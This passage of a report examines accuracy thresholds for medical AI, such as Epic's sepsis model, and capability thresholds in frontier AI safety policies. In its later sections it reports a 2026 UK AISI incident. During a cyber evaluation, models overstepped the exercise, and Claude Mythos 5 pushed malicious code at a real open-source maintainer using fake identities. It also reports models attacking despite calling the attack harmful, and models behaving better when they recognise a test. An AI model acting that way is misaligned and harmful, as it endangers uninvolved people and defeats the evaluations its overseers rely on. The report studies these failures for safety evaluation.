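| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis but raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would need to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all those with the condition, who had not received antibiotics in time.

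The two AUROC figures differ largely because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by flagging patients whose sepsis clinicians have already recognised. Michigan used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened.

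Epic replied that Michigan had set a low cut-off, which would be expected to produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. But Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the cut-off was within Epic's recommended range. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases already missed, and the score separates patients too poorly for any cut-off to fix both problems.

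### Version 2: better, but different in every hospital

Epic released a new model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems. For each system, they chose the cut-off that found 60% of sepsis cases:

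| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Frequency of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at all four hospitals, but a cut-off that suits one could work badly at another. For example, a cut-off of 35 suits MetroHealth, but using it at Michigan would catch well under 60% of sepsis cases. The table also shows that MetroHealth has the best specificity, yet a smaller share of its alerts are correct than at Oregon because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

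Wong and colleagues chose a sensitivity of 60% to represent a highly sensitive setting and to make the hospitals comparable. They did not derive it from the harm of missing the other 40%. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to between 42% and 54%.

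The unit of measurement makes an even larger difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without retraining it on local patients. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for each true one when it was judged once per stay by the highest relevant score. Its AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when it was judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

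Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alerts aren't counted. Patients without sepsis usually have shorter stays, which gives the model fewer chances to be wrong. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its results depend on the chosen time window. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden. When the researchers simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alerts suppressed later useful ones.

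The definition of sepsis also matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a locally trained version 2 had AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three established definitions, on the same 198,494 hospital visits and stays. A hospital that required 0.90 would approve the model under one definition and reject it under the other two. Sepsis was rarest under the definition that gave the highest AUROC. At the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, only 7% of alerts were correct under that definition, compared with 11% under the one used to train the model.

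Wong and colleagues report that 95 health care organisations were using version 2 of the model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

### What "appropriate" accuracy requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but, unlike the UN lane-keeping regulation, gives no number. AI systems in medical devices are high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device. This would probably include software like IDx-DR.

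Accuracy here means how well a system does its intended job, which is broader than the usual meaning, the share of answers that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that judging this requires four choices that are partly technical and partly about values. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

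**The metric.** Melanoma is rare, so software that never reports it can be correct almost all the time. In the last row of the table of 1,000 patients, a system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate, compared with 91% for the system that finds 17 of the 20 ill people. One remedy is to give missed cases more weight. Suppose one cut-off leads to 3 missed cases and 88 false alarms, and a higher one to 6 missed cases and 40 false alarms (invented figures). The lower cut-off is better only if a missed case counts for more than 16 false alarms. Statistics can't determine that weight, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people reject any such weighting of a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

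Developers often combine sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct into a single F1 score. A system that finds 90% of melanomas and is right in half of its alarms scores 0.64, the same as one that finds half of melanomas and is right in 90% of its alarms. For a patient with melanoma, the first is clearly better. Reporting the metrics separately reveals this difference, but each then needs its own threshold, as in the IDx-DR trial. The Act requires developers to list and justify their metrics, but does not explicitly require them to report each metric separately.

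The test patients must resemble the people on whom the system will be used, including smaller groups. The Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for specific groups as well as overall. In the Boston sepsis results, for example, accuracy varied with age. The model found 62% of all sepsis cases, but only 35% of those in patients under 34. It found 67% of cases in patients over 69, but also raised a false alarm for about one in three patients in that age group who didn't have sepsis.

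Small groups make such figures uncertain. The youngest patients had only 54 sepsis cases, so the 95% interval around the 35% runs from about 24% to 49%. The IDx-DR trial analysed only 12 Asian participants, of whom perhaps three had the disease. Its finding that race had no significant effect on sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that the system works equally well for them. The uncertainty grows when developers look at combined groups, such as older Black women. Several photographs of one patient don't help much, since they are not independent samples. The FDA's rules for retinal software forbid treating them as independent without good reason.

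A developer setting an acceptance threshold could require the system to match a human, but must then decide whether that means an average doctor or the best one. The system's role matters too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with lower performance. The developer also has to decide whether every group must reach the threshold, and how much of the uncertainty interval must lie above it. IDx-DR would have failed if its whole interval for sensitivity had needed to be above 85%.

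Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for a law that covers so many uses. That seems right for the Act as a whole, but regulators and developers can still agree on thresholds for each product. The FDA and IDx did so before the trial, so the company could not lower the thresholds after seeing the results. However, those thresholds came without an explanation of why they were acceptable for patients.

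### When the duty applies, and what the standards add

From August 2027, authorities may impose fines of up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (April 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed postponing these rules, so the date may have changed.

Developers can show compliance by following harmonised European standards, although these are voluntary. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft in January 2026 and is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave acceptable error rates to developers, because standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements and experts disagree about the right levels. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy,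 but it was unclear whether anyone was developing them. A developer may therefore follow the standard fully and still have to persuade an assessor that missing, for example, 13% of cases is appropriate.

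## Frontier language models: capability thresholds and what the tests reach

The EU AI Act leaves developers of medical systems to argue what accuracy is "appropriate". Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language models, have even more freedom, because they mostly write their own safety thresholds, run the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also can't list all the operating scenarios, because people use the same model to write letters, fix software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

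The companies therefore concentrate on a few dangerous abilities. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping untrained people make a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards. A developer that wants to release a model with ordinary safeguards needs the model to score low on tests of these abilities. A test that misses some of what the model can do makes the model look safer than it is.

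### What the frameworks require

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). These are the thresholds in version 3.4, in force since July 2026:

| Threshold | Ability | Numbers in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helping people with basic technical training | None |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replacing scarce, world-leading specialists | Specialists number in the hundreds; the comparison is with the AI models of 2023 |
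| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly able to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | None |
| Automated research | Replacing large research teams, or dramatically speeding up their work | Costs within a factor of five; double the rate of progress |

For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It gives no figure for "significantly".

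OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI called its levels High and Critical, and Google DeepMind called its levels Critical Capability Levels.

Anthropic has changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a capability threshold. The first version of its policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set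 the pace. This is a serious argument, but the change makes the policy's strictest measures depend on what competitors do.

### From "significantly help" to a ratio

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in May 2025, let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. A model past a threshold needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment to confirm that these were enough. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not established that the model had reached the biological threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

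This rightly counted uncertainty against the model, as the stricter reading of the IDx-DR floor would have done.

To apply such a rule, testers can measure uplift, which is how much access to a model increases novices' success at a simulation of the dangerous activity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials in which some novices work through the simulation with a model and others without one.

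Suppose that novices score 20% on average without the model and 40% with it, an uplift of 2, and that the company considers an uplift of 3 too dangerous (all invented figures). With ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual scores, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1 to 4, so the company can't rule out an uplift of 3. With 40 people in each group and the same averages, the interval is 1.4 to 2.8, so the company can rule out an uplift of 3 for the same model. A precautionary rule therefore rewards developers for running larger trials, which is a point in its favour.

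The ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. If they already score 50%, the uplift can't exceed 2, because the highest possible score with the model is 100%. As search engines and other companies' models improve, each new model could appear to add less, even as novices become more dangerous. This may be why Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares the model with a world that has only the AI of 2023.

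Finding a basis for a limit like 3 is much harder. Aviation engineers could work backwards from a tolerable number of failures per flight hour. The same calculation for a biological attack would need figures that nobody has reliably estimated: the number of people who might try, their chance of success, and how well a simulation predicts a real attack.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only as long as the model does badly on it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers and researchers kept building harder tests to find something the models still couldn't do. By early 2026 this was failing, and models were saturating even the tasks of METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

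A common statistical model shows what saturation does to the evidence. Let *C* be the capability of a model and *D* the difficulty of a test. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability rises by 2, it scores 88%, so the improvement is obvious. A model that starts 3 above the difficulty scores 95%, and the same improvement raises its score only to 99%, a difference that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide.

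Developers can respond by combining many tests. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which Anthropic adapted for its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, places models and tests on one scale. A model doesn't have to take every test, and its position shows which tests have become too easy for it. But the index can't make up for a lack of hard tests. If a model gets nearly everything right, the data show only that it is somewhere above the hardest test on the scale.

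The problem remained in November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on the abilities that matter for automating AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains the most definite number in its policy. The threshold is met if models replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning as much progress in one year as the previous trend would have produced in two, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

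The policy illustrates this with a baseline in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean a factor of 81 in one year.

Figures for Mythos Preview show how much room this leaves. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of how fast its models' index scores were rising before and after a chosen breakpoint:

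| Where the trend line bends | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The rate of progress has nearly doubled if the trend line bends at Opus 4.5, but has more than quadrupled if it bends one model later. On the graph, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, about 161, which is roughly 48 points a year, or three times the old rate. All of these figures depend heavily on the score of a single new model.

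The policy guards against part of this problem by requiring the new rate to be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI. But it sets no minimum period for the faster progress, and it allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as on what it has observed. This is sensible for a warning sign, because waiting for three more generations might take too long, but it leaves the company to decide when a jump has become a trend.

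Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of capability, as one degree does for temperature. Suppose that successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 5. The last step is twice as large as the one before. On a logarithmic scale, which ranks the models in the same order, it is only 1.26 times as large. This difficulty also affects Anthropic's definition, even though it is in years, because someone still has to extend the old trend into the future, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

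### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Without a decisive test, assessors have to look at how a company works. METR did this at Anthropic in October 2026, with extensive access, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

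METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's policy now also requires regular Risk Reports, which weigh capabilities, threats and safeguards together, and Anthropic aims to have outside experts review them. This is probably better than relying on a saturated test, but other researchers can't repeat the assessment the way they did with the UN's model drivers.

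### The July 2026 incident

Capability thresholds concern what a model could do for someone, or could do if it tried. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring one such capability, some of the models did harmful things that nobody had asked for.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models were asked to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. To see the models' full ability, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure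 its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The runs were not independent, so the 95% interval of about 11% to 35%, which assumes independence, does not apply. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

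The conditions were also unusual because a mistake in some prompts led the model to infer that no permitted solution existed, though it also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, but it is still clear evidence of a gap in the tests. AISI had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. General security monitoring detected the traffic, since the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran.

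### Right answers, wrong actions

Mythos 5 may not have understood that its target was real, since it had repeatedly described the maintainer as part of the exercise. In work for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

They took the summary of earlier work that the model would have received just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. In some trials they let the model continue while another program simulated the internet. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

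With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as out of bounds and harmful to a real person, but it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 trials (12%, 95% interval about 3% to 31%).

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. The size of this gap between what the models did and what they said depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

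Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well for judgement on a question-and-answer test about situations in which it went on to attack. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but still wouldn't test how the model acts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check this.

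Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail, even if it behaves equally well at every step. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that tests of single exchanges miss risks that build up over a long interaction, and that testers should judge the whole interaction. An agent that fails on one step in 1,000, independently each time, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a task of 1,000 steps. In practice the steps depend on each other, and an early mistake may make later ones more likely.

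### Eight models in 100 simulated scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and why it stopped if it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
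| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models in the table have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same inclinations might attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack more often. An acceptance threshold of, say, 1% would pass the last two models despite this difference.

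Testing only 100 scenarios also limits what a result of zero attacks can show. A rate of 0.3% implies around 300 runs, so the researchers probably ran each scenario about three times. If Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, the rule of three would put its rate below 1%. But repeated runs of one scenario have much in common, and counting each scenario only once raises the bound to 3%. That bound applies only to cybersecurity challenges like these.

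### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that the researchers might be testing their behaviour. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and never attacks in those, and attacks in a share *b* of the rest. The measured rate is

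(1 − *r*) × *b*

A model that recognises 90% of the tests and attacks in 10% of the others would have a measured rate of 1%. Recognition also weakens a perfect score. If a model makes no attack in 300 runs but recognises 270 of them as tests, only 30 runs show how it behaves otherwise, and the rule of three gives a bound of 10% instead of 1%. (These figures are invented, and real models don't always behave well when they suspect a test.)

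Measuring *r* is hard. Testers can read the model's written reasoning, but it may leave things out. They can also ask the model afterwards what the test was for. When asked, Mythos 5 identified it as a test of its behaviour 45% of the time, far above the 2%, though the question may have prompted the thought.

Recognising that the surroundings are artificial could instead make a model attack more freely, if it thinks that nobody is real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously, partly because Mythos 5 called real people simulated and some models believe they are in a simulation even in actual use.

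XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer Claude models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. AISI's caution seems justified, because its results fit either explanation. A fair comparison would need tests that old and new models recognise equally rarely, and these are becoming harder to build. AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra from its reconstruction of the incident for this reason.

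UK AISI had pointed to another weakness in earlier work on whether models sabotage safety research. A sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, so a test in which it lacked that confidence would miss the tendency.

### Counting operations instead

A law can avoid these difficulties by basing its threshold on the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate this before training starts, and the model's behavior doesn't affect it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*), though a model can also qualify on other grounds.

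Training compute is only a proxy for danger, and it has become a loose one. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports the figure, attributing it to Anthropic's chief science officer.

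In a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, one commenter notes that because the statement says "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. According to the original post, if dangerous models can be trained with less computation, more developers could train them on clusters that nobody monitors, which could undermine international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters.

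Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. His remarks appear in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic called the threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

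Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency used as an example in Anthropic's policy, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 10<sup>25</sup> in just over two years. Lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold again, and it would eventually cover models from many small developers. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, but this brings back the problem of measuring both.

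OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss and other measurements, and stop at each level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, which it learns to do before it learns to act as an assistant. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

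Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so it would not go out of date the way 10<sup>26</sup> has. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave safely. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do and how they behave.

### Should a threshold be a number?

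Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a convincing argument for safety, much as the UN now does for driverless cars. The history of the tests supports this approach, because models have outgrown so many benchmarks that a limit set in 2024 as a score on a particular one would probably be useless by now. A safety argument can also include evidence that nobody planned to collect, such as the July incident.

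The weakness is that people can disagree about what the words require, and the developer usually decides first. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as conceding that its earlier thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. In its current policy, Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation.

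Gipiškis and colleagues give a different reason for not leaving the decision to the company. They argue that whether a risk is acceptable is partly a moral question, which neither the safety engineers nor their managers should settle alone. In older industries, engineers can often look up a threshold in a standard that lawmakers have approved, but general-purpose AI has no such standard yet.

Developers could keep the qualitative threshold and still commit to numbers before each assessment. For an uplift trial, they would publish the number of participants and the largest uplift they would accept. For the doubling of progress, they would state how they will draw the trend line and how many models it must include. The numbers could change from one model to the next as tests stop being informative, but a company could no longer choose between 1.86 and 4.28 after seeing both.
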